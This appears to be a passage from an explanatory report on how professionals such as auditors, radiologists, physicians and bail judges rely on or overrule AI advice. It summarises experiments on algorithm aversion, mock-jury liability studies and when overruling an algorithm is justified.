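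If most conflicting alerts are false, the low trust in that last figure is accurate rather than a sign of extreme under-reliance. It matters more whether radiologists look again at a scan when they distrust the alert, which the survey did not measure. The figure also counts neutral answers as a lack of agreement, so it does not show that the other 97% actively distrusted the AI. Still, 35.4% of respondents agreed that the system reduced their risk of overlooking a subtle bleed on a busy shift.

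In written comments, radiologists often blamed false alarms on calcium deposits and image artefacts, which an experienced reader can recognise once they know where to look. Some asked for the AI to mark the suspected bleed more precisely, which would make each alert quicker to check. Others complained that alerts arrived after they had interpreted the scan.

Reducing false alarms would help more than improving detection. In the example with 1,000 scans, raising sensitivity from 90% to 98% would increase the share of true alerts only from about 15% to 17%. Raising specificity to 98% instead would cut false alarms from 98 to about 20, and nearly half of the alerts would then be true. Even then, only about one in twelve alerts that contradicted the radiologist would be right.

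## Auditors' discount on estimates that come from an algorithm

A radiologist who dismisses alerts after a run of false alarms is responding to that system's record. People can also show algorithm aversion, a bias against algorithms as such, toward a system with no track record. Several of the experiments that test professionals for this bias were done with auditors.

Auditors check whether a company's accounts are fairly stated, and many figures in those accounts are estimates. A bank, for example, sets aside an allowance for loans that it expects borrowers not to repay in full. Its managers estimate the allowance and have an incentive to keep it low, because a larger allowance reduces profit. The auditor may get an independent figure from a valuation specialist at the audit firm. If that figure contradicts management's, the auditor decides how large a correction to propose. The correction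 as a share of the difference between the two figures is 0 if the auditor accepts management's estimate and 1 if the auditor adopts the specialist's. This share works much like a weight of advice, except that the starting point is management's estimate and not the auditor's own.

### The same evidence from a person and from an AI

*Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) found that auditors proposed smaller adjustments when their firm's contrary evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a human specialist. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the participants were 170 audit seniors at the four largest accounting firms, with an average of four years' experience. Only 4% had worked with AI on an audit.

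Participants took the role of the auditor in charge at a fictional client, Heartland National Bank. Property prices had risen quickly, so the appraisals of the real estate securing the bank's loans were out of date. The bank and the audit firm had both raised the values, but the bank had raised them further. Higher property values mean smaller expected loan losses, and the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million according to the audit firm's figures. The bank's choice of indices also suggested bias, because it had consulted only the two most aggressive of the three property price indices that the audit firm used. Management said it was confident in its method and preferred not to adjust its estimate.

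Some participants read that the contrary evidence came from the firm's own valuation specialists, while the others read that it came from an AI system called Amadeus. Both sources used the same method and produced the same reports. Both groups read that the firm considered the source reasonably accurate and had approved it for use as audit evidence.

The experiment also varied how management had updated the property values. In one version, the bank applied monthly market data uniformly to every loan. In the other, it relied on the judgement of loan officers and credit analysts, who could use comparable sales or conversations with brokers. The published paper calls these relatively objective and relatively subjective inputs. Management's final values were the same in both versions. The table gives the average adjustment for each group, with its share of the $28 million in brackets.

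| Source of the contrary evidence | Management used subjective inputs | Management used objective inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialist | $22.1 million (79%) | $19.8 million (71%) |
| AI system | $19.9 million (71%) | $11.2 million (40%) |
| Discount on the AI | $2.2 million | $8.6 million |

When management had used market data, auditors proposed adjustments that were 43% smaller if the evidence against management's estimate came from the AI. If the bank had accepted their average proposal, its earnings would still have been almost $17 million too high, according to the audit firm's figures. When management had used subjective inputs, the discount was $2.2 million, which could be due to chance.

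The difference between the two discounts is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers excluded 29 people who misremembered the source of the evidence or management's method. Twelve of them were in the group with AI evidence and objective inputs, compared with three in the group with a human specialist and subjective inputs. When everyone was included, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Even with the 29 excluded, the published standard errors imply that the discount with objective inputs could be anywhere from almost nothing to about $13 million larger.

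### Why management's market data counted for more against the AI

Commerford and colleagues assume that when people weigh competing evidence, strengthening one side reduces the weight they give the other. Auditors tend to be more comfortable with figures they can trace and verify, which should make market data more persuasive than a loan officer's opinion. The researchers predicted that this advantage would matter more when the opposing evidence came from an AI.

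The auditors' answers to a later questionnaire fit that account. They rated management's evidence more highly when it rested on market data, whichever source had contradicted it. But a good opinion of management's evidence led to clearly smaller adjustments only among auditors whose contrary evidence came from the AI. The AI label seems to have changed how much management's evidence influenced their adjustments without changing how good they thought it was. They gave these ratings after proposing an adjustment, though, so some may have chosen a rating to match it.

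A fixed discount on all evidence from an AI explains only part of this pattern, unless chance made one group's average unusually low. If auditors adjust in proportion to the specialist's share of the combined strength of both sides' evidence, three of the table's four cells imply that evidence from the AI has about two thirds of the strength of the same evidence from a person. With that discount, auditors in the fourth cell, who had AI evidence and objective inputs, should have proposed about $17 million. They proposed $11 million.

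Market data can also be a poor reason to trust management. The bank chose which indices to use, and replacing even one would change the estimated value of every property. An auditor reassured by the uniform calculation may overlook that choice.

### What the label may have told the auditors

The reports were identical, so differences in the evidence cannot explain the discount. But auditors may have inferred something about the source from its label. The human specialists had advanced degrees and experience with many audits, while the AI came from a partnership with a technology company and drew on specialists' input. Participants were more worried about the AI's knowledge and expertise than about the human specialists'.

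The researchers controlled for this concern and for how objective each source seemed, and concluded that auditors discounted the AI's estimates mainly because the source was not human. The discount remained significant with these controls, but the source explained about two thirds less of the variation in auditors' adjustments. Much of the discount may therefore reflect doubts about the AI's competence. Those doubts might be a form of aversion, or a sensible response to an unfamiliar system that came with a general assurance but no accuracy figures.

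Auditors also thought that management would be harder to convince with evidence from an AI. They could therefore have proposed smaller adjustments because of what they thought the client would accept, or because of what they could defend if someone later assigned blame. The results stayed significant after controlling for the first explanation. Managers may also be easier to persuade than auditors expect. Cassandra Estep, interviewed in Emory Business' *The Use of AI in Financial Reporting*, says that in one situation in her team's experiment, managers were willing to accept auditors' proposed adjustments, although this arguably went against their incentives.

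### More detailed explanations

The case had no correct answer, so auditors may have given the AI too little weight or the human specialists too much. Commerford and Holman (2022) offer some evidence on this in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*. They expected the label to matter most when auditors had little other information, because people who cannot examine an argument closely tend to rely on simple cues such as who made it.

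The study's 98 audit managers, who averaged seven years' experience, examined an insurer's reserve for future claims. Management had set the reserve at $560 million, assuming that people would permanently travel 16% less than before the pandemic and so have fewer car accidents. The audit firm's specialist, human or AI, expected travel to be only 10% lower and put the reserve at $588 million. All the managers received a brief outline of the specialist's method and assumptions, and half also received a section on the factors behind the travel forecast.

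| Source of the contrary evidence | Brief explanation | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialist | $19.2 million | $15.7 million |
| AI system | $12.8 million | $16.7 million |

With the brief explanation, managers proposed adjustments that were $6.4 million smaller when the evidence came from the AI than when it came from a human specialist. With the detailed explanation, the gap nearly disappeared, as adjustments rose for the AI and fell for the human specialist. If the detailed explanation led to better adjustments, managers given the brief one had put too little weight on the AI and too much on the human specialist. In that case, a firm that compared its auditors' use of AI with their use of human specialists would overstate how much they under-rely on AI.

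Neither of the two changes was significant by itself, and the overall pattern barely reached significance on a one-sided test. The detailed section was also a good argument for the specialist's forecast. Commerford and Holman did not test a detailed explanation of a bad estimate, which might have persuaded managers just as well.

### An algorithm that learns

A firm can also change how auditors see its AI by describing it differently. *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* (Ulla and Commerford, 2023) cites earlier research in which people became more reluctant to use algorithms as uncertainty increased. One possible reason is that people think an algorithm follows fixed rules, while a person can change approach when conditions change. If so, uncertainty should make people less reluctant to use an algorithm they believe can adapt than one they believe is fixed.

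In the first experiment, 100 auditors assessed the value of an oil and gas company's patent for drilling technology. The company had already written the patent down by $13.2 million, and the audit firm's system implied a further write-down of $10.5 million. Some auditors read that the system used fixed algorithms, and others read that it learned and improved over time. The patent's value depended on future gas prices, and the auditors saw price forecasts that either followed a steady path or swung widely and diverged. In the second experiment, 145 people with business degrees estimated the patent's value themselves, saw the system's figure, which was always 20% lower than their own, and could then revise their estimates.

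| | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' adjustment, fixed algorithm | $6.7 million | $5.0 million |
| Auditors' adjustment, learning algorithm | $5.7 million | $6.6 million |
| Business graduates' weight of advice, fixed algorithm | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Business graduates' weight of advice, learning algorithm | 0.62 | 0.75 |

When uncertainty was high, both the auditors and the business graduates relied more on the learning algorithm than on the fixed one. The auditors seem mainly to have lost faith in the fixed algorithm, while the graduates seem to have gained faith in the learning one. Among auditors, the $1.6 million difference between the two algorithms under high uncertainty could be due to chance.

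Neither experiment included a human adviser, so they show which algorithms people prefer but don't directly test algorithm aversion. Still, the business graduates moved at least 60% of the way to the system's estimate in every condition, compared with the 30% that is usual in research on advice. Whatever made the auditors in the bank case discount the AI does not make everyone ignore algorithms.

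*The Accounting Review* published the paper in 2025. In Gies Business' *Study* (2025), Ulla says that how a firm describes its system can significantly influence how much people rely on it. This gives firms an easy but risky way to raise reliance, because the participants had no evidence that the learning algorithm was more accurate, and a firm could describe a poor system in the same terms.

### Chest X-rays under two labels

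In a similar experiment in medicine, radiologists spoke less favourably of advice labelled as coming from an AI, but their diagnoses showed no such discount. In *Do as AI Say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine a set of chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI.

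Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but the other physicians, who had less experience with X-rays, did not. The label made no detectable difference to the accuracy of either group's diagnoses. Both groups did worse after wrong advice, whether they thought it came from an AI or a person.

These radiologists' diagnoses gave no sign that they rejected correct AI advice more often, although a hospital that surveyed them might have concluded that they were averse to AI and expected them to do so. Ratings of quality are therefore poor evidence of under-reliance, for the same reason that trust questionnaires are.

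One possible reason the label affects auditors' decisions but not radiologists' is that a radiologist can compare the advice with the image, whereas an auditor often cannot check a forecast of property values or travel habits and has to decide whom to believe. The smaller gap between human and AI advice after a detailed explanation fits this idea. Studies in the two fields also measured different outcomes. An auditor's proposed adjustment can shift slightly with a small loss of confidence in the source, while a diagnosis changes only if the loss is large enough to tip the decision.

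### Where the idea of algorithm aversion came from

*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, made the term widely known. Participants forecast outcomes such as students' performance and chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model or on human judgement. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecasts. After seeing the model make mistakes, people lost confidence in it more quickly than in a person who made larger mistakes.

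That account does not fit the auditors well, because they discounted the AI from the start, without ever seeing Amadeus make a mistake. In the 2015 experiments, people who had not seen the model perform were more willing to use it than those who had. "Algorithm aversion" thus covers at least two patterns that call for different remedies. People who overreact to an AI's mistakes need to compare its errors with their own, while people who doubt an untested system need evidence that it works.

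Other experiments with identical advice have had conflicting results. In a 2009 study by Önkal and colleagues, cited by Commerford and colleagues, people forecasting stock prices gave advice more weight when they thought it came from a person rather than a statistical model. Lay people in experiments by Logg and colleagues preferred the algorithm, and so did the palliative-care clinicians who estimated patients' survival. A general preference for human advice cannot explain all of these results.

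### Does the discount survive daily use?

Some recent evidence suggests that the discount depends on how auditors feel about their own skills. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with highly experienced auditors, who generally ranked analytical thinking among their strongest skills and data analytics and IT among their weakest. The researchers then asked some of them to write about a strong skill and others about a weak one, before an apparently separate task. Moone (2026) adds in *Study* that the participants came from major firms in the Netherlands and worked with pen and paper to avoid distractions.

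In the task, a client had chosen an aggressive discount rate, the rate that converts future income into a present value. A human specialist's critical conclusion and qualifications were the same in every case, but the specialist relied on AI either more or less heavily. Auditors who had written about a weak skill gave the advice less weight and judged the specialist less competent when the specialist relied heavily on AI, but those who had written about a strong skill did not. In the second experiment, auditors who had written about a strong skill also gave AI-based advice more weight than a control group who had described their commute.

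Peecher and colleagues conclude that auditors discount the advice to protect themselves, because they fear that their expertise is losing value. A writing exercise changed how much auditors discounted the advice even though it told them nothing about the AI's quality, which suggests that they were not responding to quality alone. But auditors who have just been reminded of their weak data skills may also reasonably feel less able to check an AI's work. And because the specialist's advice was always good, the experiments cannot show whether writing about one's strengths improves judgement or makes people more receptive to any advice based on AI.

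Recent experiments outside auditing also found this aversion. In two studies with 1,199 participants, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, confirmed that people can judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's identical ones. As their title suggests, presenting algorithms as the conventional choice can counter this bias. If so, aversion may weaken as AI becomes a normal part of professional work.

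In a laboratory experiment, *When it really matters* (2026) found that people were less willing to use an algorithm that was recognisably better than a human expert when the decision was especially important. A professional who readily uses AI for routine work may therefore still resist it in cases where a mistake would do the most harm. Experienced participants in Harvey and Fischer's study, by contrast, were more willing to use human advice when the decision was important.

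Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviews economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and finds evidence of both aversion to AI and appreciation of it. People underuse good systems in some settings, for example because they find them opaque or want to keep control, and over-rely on deficient ones in others.

None of these experiments compares professionals who use AI every day with similar colleagues who do not. Only 4% of the auditors in the bank case and 18% of the managers in the insurance case had worked with AI, so they may have been reacting to its novelty. Regular use would remove the novelty, but it would also show auditors the system's mistakes, and seeing mistakes put people off in the 2015 experiments.

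## Accountability and legal liability for overruling AI

The auditors who discounted an AI's estimate of loan losses may have wanted a figure they could defend if someone later blamed them. Clinicians have the same concern. A professional who is personally accountable for a decision will prefer one they can justify in their own terms, and an AI's answer is hard to justify if nobody can explain how the system reached it.

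This explanation combines a duty to justify decisions with a fear of being sued, and the two can conflict. A radiologist who has to explain a report to colleagues has a reason to leave out an AI finding that they cannot see on the scan. But the prospect of a lawsuit is a reason to include it, because if the finding turns out to be real, the patient's lawyer can show that the radiologist ignored a warning.

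### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

There are few legal precedents for malpractice involving AI, so researchers ask members of the public to judge invented cases. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), writing in *NEJM AI*, did this with 1,334 adults. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and 682 read about one who missed a lung cancer that killed the patient. They then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, the legal obligation to treat patients with professional skill and diligence. Within each case, the researchers varied only what participants learned about AI. The table shows the share who sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

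| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI caught it, and half of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants were much more likely to blame the radiologist for missing an abnormality if the AI had caught it. The radiologist had no clear protection from blame if the AI had missed it too, because the difference between 50.0% and 56.3% could be due to chance.

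It can be fair to blame someone more for missing a bleed after a warning, since an alert is a reason to look harder. The strength of that reason depends on how many alerts are false. When participants learned that half the alerts were false, the share siding with the patient in the brain bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. In the lung cancer case it fell only from 78.7% to 73.1%, which could be due to chance with about 136 people in each group.

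In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything right and feel more sympathy for radiologists once they learn that it doesn't. That explanation fits the effect of the false alarms better than the effect of the 1% figure, which makes the AI sound very accurate. Participants may have concluded that a bleed that such a good system missed must have been hard to see.

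Error rates would matter even more in a real trial, because courts see only the cases that went wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 head scans, about 100 alerts contradicted the radiologist, and 98 of those were false. If one of the two missed bleeds led to a lawsuit, the jury would hear about the alert the radiologist wrongly dismissed, but it would hear about the 98 correct dismissals only if the defence brought them up.

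### Reading the scan twice

Jurors also seem to care about how the radiologist reached the wrong conclusion. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study by the same team, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. In the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flags the head scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. The patient then receives a blood thinner and suffers irreversible brain damage.

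In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's alert, and 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) found a breach of the duty of care. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after the alert, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) found a breach.

The lower figure is close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient in the first experiment when no AI was involved. A second reading may therefore remove most of the extra blame for overruling a correct AI, although comparisons between separate experiments are imprecise. The experiment can't show whether the second look or the independent first judgement impressed participants. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reading twice would also help a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

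This protection could lead to more errors. In the face-matching experiment, people who had to wait for the AI's advice were more likely to reject correct advice. A hospital that made radiologists read every scan before seeing the AI's answer might reduce the blame for each wrongly dismissed alert but increase the number of alerts wrongly dismissed.

### Why fear of lawsuits should lead to deference

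In these experiments, radiologists received extra blame when they overruled an AI that was right. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit therefore has a reason to follow an alert they doubt. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, told Penn State that disagreeing with AI has become too risky for radiologists and that patients face unnecessary tests and anxiety as a result. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Bernstein also worries about "defensive medicine", in which clinicians order extra scans and examinations to protect themselves.

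The pressure to defer to AI applies mainly to its alarms, because dismissing a true alarm usually does more harm than accepting a false one. So the legally safest policy is to report a finding whenever either the radiologist or the AI suspects one. A radiologist who did this would accept the AI's alarms but overrule many of its all-clears, including correct ones.

Fear of lawsuits could explain why radiologists in the prostate study kept cancer diagnoses that the AI had rightly contradicted, but not why they also dismissed cancers that the AI had flagged, or why clinicians in the head scan trial missed subtle bleeds despite correct advice.

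Participants in the six simulated second-opinion studies could not be sued, but they rejected about two thirds of correct advice, so under-reliance can occur without any legal threat. Fear of lawsuits could have affected them only through habits formed in daily practice.

### Following AI away from standard care

Legal scholars have worried that malpractice law would discourage physicians from following AI. Courts traditionally compare a physician with what others in the profession normally do, so a physician who follows an AI's unusual recommendation seems to take a legal risk. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this concern with a survey of US adults and analysed 1,356 responses. In their hypothetical case, an AI recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or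 an unusual 4,500 mg. The physician either follows the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the patient is harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new samples of US and German adults and with 248 physicians from four German university hospitals. The physicians' ratings give some idea of how colleagues would judge a doctor in court, because German courts appoint medical experts whose opinions are often decisive. Higher ratings mean a lower risk of liability.

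| Physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| High dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| High dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

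In the 2020 survey, a physician's rating rose by 1.22 points when the AI supported the dose given, whether or not that dose was standard. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by only 0.68 points, so it didn't fully make up for rejecting the AI's advice. A physician who overruled an unusual recommendation and gave the standard dose was rated lower than one who followed the AI.

Tobia and colleagues expected the legal incentive to follow AI to grow as its use became more common. In the 2023 survey, however, the AI's support added only 0.42 points to US adults' ratings. The researchers had changed the question's wording and how they recruited participants, so opinion may have shifted less than the difference in results implies.

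The German physicians were more lenient than either group of lay people, but they too gave lower ratings to a doctor who had overruled the AI, by half a point on average. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that all three groups judged following and overruling the AI's unusual advice about equally, though their test could not rule out differences smaller than half a standard deviation. Still, these ratings don't suggest that a physician would be legally safer rejecting the AI's advice.

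The ratings measure how people judge a physician after a patient is harmed. Tobia and colleagues point out that a physician's legal risk also depends on how likely the harm is. If a physician has good reason to think the AI's dose is dangerous, overruling it may lower the risk of a lawsuit, even though a jury would be harsher if something went wrong.

### What patients think of a doctor who contradicts AI

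Patients may react to a disagreement between an AI and a clinician long before anyone knows which was right. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,606 US adults imagined having a scan for lung cancer. Some read that the AI and the radiologist agreed on a low risk of 1 to 2% and a repeat scan in six months. Others read that one of the two put the risk at 5 to 15% and recommended immediate further imaging.

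| | Agreement with the radiologist (1 to 6) | Would recommend the radiologist (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 4.57 | 7.24 |
| Radiologist and AI agreed | 4.55 | 7.40 |
| Radiologist recommended more testing than the AI | 4.63 | 7.43 |
| Radiologist recommended less testing than the AI | 4.01 | 6.47 |

Contradicting the AI hurt radiologists' standing with participants only when the radiologists recommended less testing. Participants weren't told who was right, so a radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm could also lose a patient's confidence. Participants may not have been deferring to the AI, since a possible cancer risk of 5 to 15% is a good reason to want another test. But their reaction puts the same pressure on radiologists as the mock juries do, to accept the AI's alarms and to keep their own suspicions when it raises none.

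### Does having to justify a decision change how people use advice?

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone who may evaluate it. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) point out that accountable people examine information more critically but also try to anticipate what their audience will accept. They may therefore favour whichever source the audience finds more credible, which could be the AI.

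In one experiment, 410 people recruited online estimated the value of a house they were told to imagine owning. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell, which is an operating decision. Others had to report it on a loan application that a lender would review, a reporting decision that involves more accountability. Everyone then saw a value 6% below their own estimate, from either a property website's algorithm or an estate agent. Some also read that 90% of that adviser's valuations were accurate.

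| Weight of advice on the algorithm | Deciding whether to sell | Reporting to a lender |
|---|---|---|
| No accuracy rate given | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 90% accuracy rate given | 0.65 | 0.70 |

When people were not told the algorithm's accuracy rate, those who had to report their estimate to a lender relied on the algorithm more than those deciding whether to sell. If accountability made people reject a machine's advice, the first group should have relied on it less. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that an algorithm's figure is easier to defend because it looks objective. In a smaller experiment with 101 people, 54% chose the algorithm when told to give an objective estimate, compared with 37% when told to give an accurate one, though this difference could be due to chance.

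In the reporting task, learning the accuracy rate raised the weight people gave the estate agent's advice from 0.58 to 0.79 but hardly changed the weight they gave the algorithm's. Some people may find a known error rate harder to excuse in a machine when they expect someone to question their decision.

The experiment is weak evidence about professionals. Participants were lay people, and those reporting to a lender felt only slightly more pressure to justify using the advice (3.8 versus 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 7). A loan application also differs from a decision to sell in ways unrelated to accountability.

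Aghazadeh and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had varied the type of decision to test how pressure to justify it affects reliance on algorithms. They cite research by Cao and colleagues (2022) on auditors' use of data analytics as evidence that people discount algorithms' advice more when the risk of inspection is high. This is the closest evidence here that accountability makes professionals rely less on machines, but it concerns data analytics, not an AI's second opinion. None of the clinical studies described here made some clinicians more accountable than others and measured whether they used AI advice differently.

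Auditors may have a legal reason for caution about using AI that radiologists lack. *The Effects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Task Complexity*, a study presented at a 2022 accounting conference, found that jurors were more likely to consider auditors negligent if an AI had performed an audit procedure than if human auditors had. The difference was larger for complex tasks, and jurors' lower trust in the AI-based approach accounted for it. In the radiology cases, the AI was a check on the radiologist's own reading, whereas in the audit study it replaced human work. People may accept AI as a safeguard but object when professionals delegate their work to it.

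### Avoiding the AI's answer altogether

Physicians act on their beliefs about the law, which may not match what juries would do. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, showed 19 US physicians a mock-up of an AI tool that recommends drugs and doses and asked how they would use it. The physicians expected to remain responsible for whatever happened to the patient. One said, "it's my license that's on the line, not the AI's." They wanted to check each recommendation against their own training and the patient's circumstances, which would let them justify the decision in their own terms.

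They were also unsure what using the tool would mean in court. Hospital record systems warn about drugs with serious risks, and a physician who clicks to confirm having read a warning accepts medical and legal responsibility. The physicians didn't know whether opening an AI recommendation would also make them responsible, or whether a lawyer could use their feedback to the tool against them. This uncertainty would lead them to avoid the tool's output. The interviews can't show how common such avoidance is, because the tool was hypothetical and the physicians described only what they would do.

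The first mock-jury experiment suggests that avoiding AI can make legal sense for a radiologist who would not change their mind anyway. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed without AI, 56.3% of jurors sided with the patient. That share rose to 72.9% when an AI had caught the bleed, and did not clearly fall when the AI had missed it too. Using the AI can therefore only worsen this radiologist's legal position, unless the jury hears about the AI's error rates. For a radiologist who is willing to reconsider, the AI may prevent both the missed bleed and the lawsuit.

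Other physicians fear liability whether they follow the AI or overrule it. Those interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study of AI in psychiatry, worried about both defending an AI-guided decision in court and the legal risk of disagreeing with the AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion* explains that using medical AI is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent, so a clinician could face a claim for following wrong advice or for ignoring correct advice. It also cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

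The law could eventually make avoiding AI riskier than using it. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that physicians could be negligent for not using a highly accurate tool that would have prevented an error.

### The proposed liability shield

Physicians have some reason to expect that they will be blamed. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, Bettelheim (2026) quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Bettelheim also describes an Alabama wrongful death case in which the developer of a heart-screening tool avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

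In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires physicians to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for the resulting errors. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) describes a framework the association published in October, which divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems.

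As described, the shield would mainly protect physicians who follow wrong advice. A physician who dismissed a correct alert would still face a malpractice claim, because that decision, not the product, would have caused the injury. The shield could therefore reduce under-reliance by making it safer to consult and follow AI, but it would also give physicians less reason to check the AI's advice. The demand for performance data could help physicians who overrule AI, since they could more easily show a jury how often the system raises false alarms.

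## When overruling the AI is justified

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a sepsis alert that, a few years ago, nearly led staff at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, to give a dialysis patient intravenous fluids, until clinicians intervened. Fluids are a standard treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but they can harm someone whose kidneys cannot remove the excess. Researchers who counted only how often staff acted on alerts would not have distinguished this rejection from a mistaken one.

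### Good reasons and the patterns they leave

The strongest reason to overrule an AI is having relevant information that it lacks. For example, clinical history improved the radiologists' readings of chest X-rays in an experiment where the AI used only the image. If professionals overrule an AI because of such information, they should be right more often than the AI in those cases, and their advantage should shrink when both work from the same information.

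Professionals may also agree with the AI about the risk but disagree about what to do. If a missed case does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, a doctor should act whenever the probability of disease is above

F / (F + M).

A doctor who considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm should act when the risk of disease is above 10%. If the AI flags only patients whose risk is above 50%, the doctor will overrule it for everyone between 10% and 50%. Most of those patients will turn out to be healthy, but the doctor still acted reasonably. A doctor who overrules the AI for this reason should overrule only its all-clears, and should rank patients by risk in the same order as the AI. Weighing the two errors differently cannot explain why someone overrules both the AI's alarms and its all-clears when the patients' risks are similar.

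Sometimes the AI predicts something other than what the professional needs to know. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians, who on average would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the onset of sepsis under a standard definition. A clinician who treats a patient before a model alerts them may thus be right even if the model predicts that onset perfectly. In such cases, clinicians should score worse than the AI on the AI's target but better on patients' health.

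A professional may also recognise that a case is unlike those the AI learned from. This would justify overruling the AI if its accuracy drops in a group of cases that professionals can recognise, and they overrule it mainly in those cases. If they overrule it just as often in routine cases, they are not responding to its weakness.

Finally, people may distrust the tool because they remember an earlier, weaker version. Their doubts were reasonable when they formed them, but the evidence is out of date. If so, users of the old version should reject more of the new version's advice than newcomers do on the same cases, and the difference should fade as they see the new version's results.

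### Outcomes that nobody sees

To test whether overruling the AI is justified, researchers need to compare the results with what the AI's answer would have achieved. But they often see only the outcome of the professional's choice.

Suppose an algorithm would release 100 defendants before trial, and a judge detains 20 of them. Of the 80 released, 8 commit an offence, a rate of 10%. The court's records don't include how many of the 20 detained defendants would have offended if released. If 10 would have, following the algorithm would have raised the rate to 18%, and the judge spotted real danger. If only 1 would have, the rate would have fallen to 9%, and the judge detained 19 people without need.

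Medical records also may not show whether a doctor was right to dismiss an alert, because the doctor may never have ordered the test that would confirm it or rule it out. Agarwal and colleagues note that even when a definitive test for a chest finding exists, whether a patient gets it depends on the radiologist's recommendation. Experiments avoid this problem by using cases with known answers, but they often give the professional and the AI the same material, which removes the private information that might have justified overruling the AI.

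### How bail judges compared with the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated the missing outcomes using 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The law required the judges to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, defined as missing a court date or a new arrest before the case ended. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from factors such as age and criminal record, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases, releasing 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detaining 12% of those it recommended releasing.

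Some judges are stricter than others, which may reflect how they weigh a possible crime against the harm of detention. To separate strictness from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared those releases with the 80% of defendants who had the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked defendants in the same order as the algorithm would have the same misconduct rate, however strict the judge was, so any difference must come from ranking them differently.

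The comparison requires knowing how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The court assigned judges to shifts almost at random, so they saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the misconduct rate in that group was close to what it would be if everyone in it were released. The researchers drew a line through all the judges' release and misconduct rates and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for a range of risk scores.

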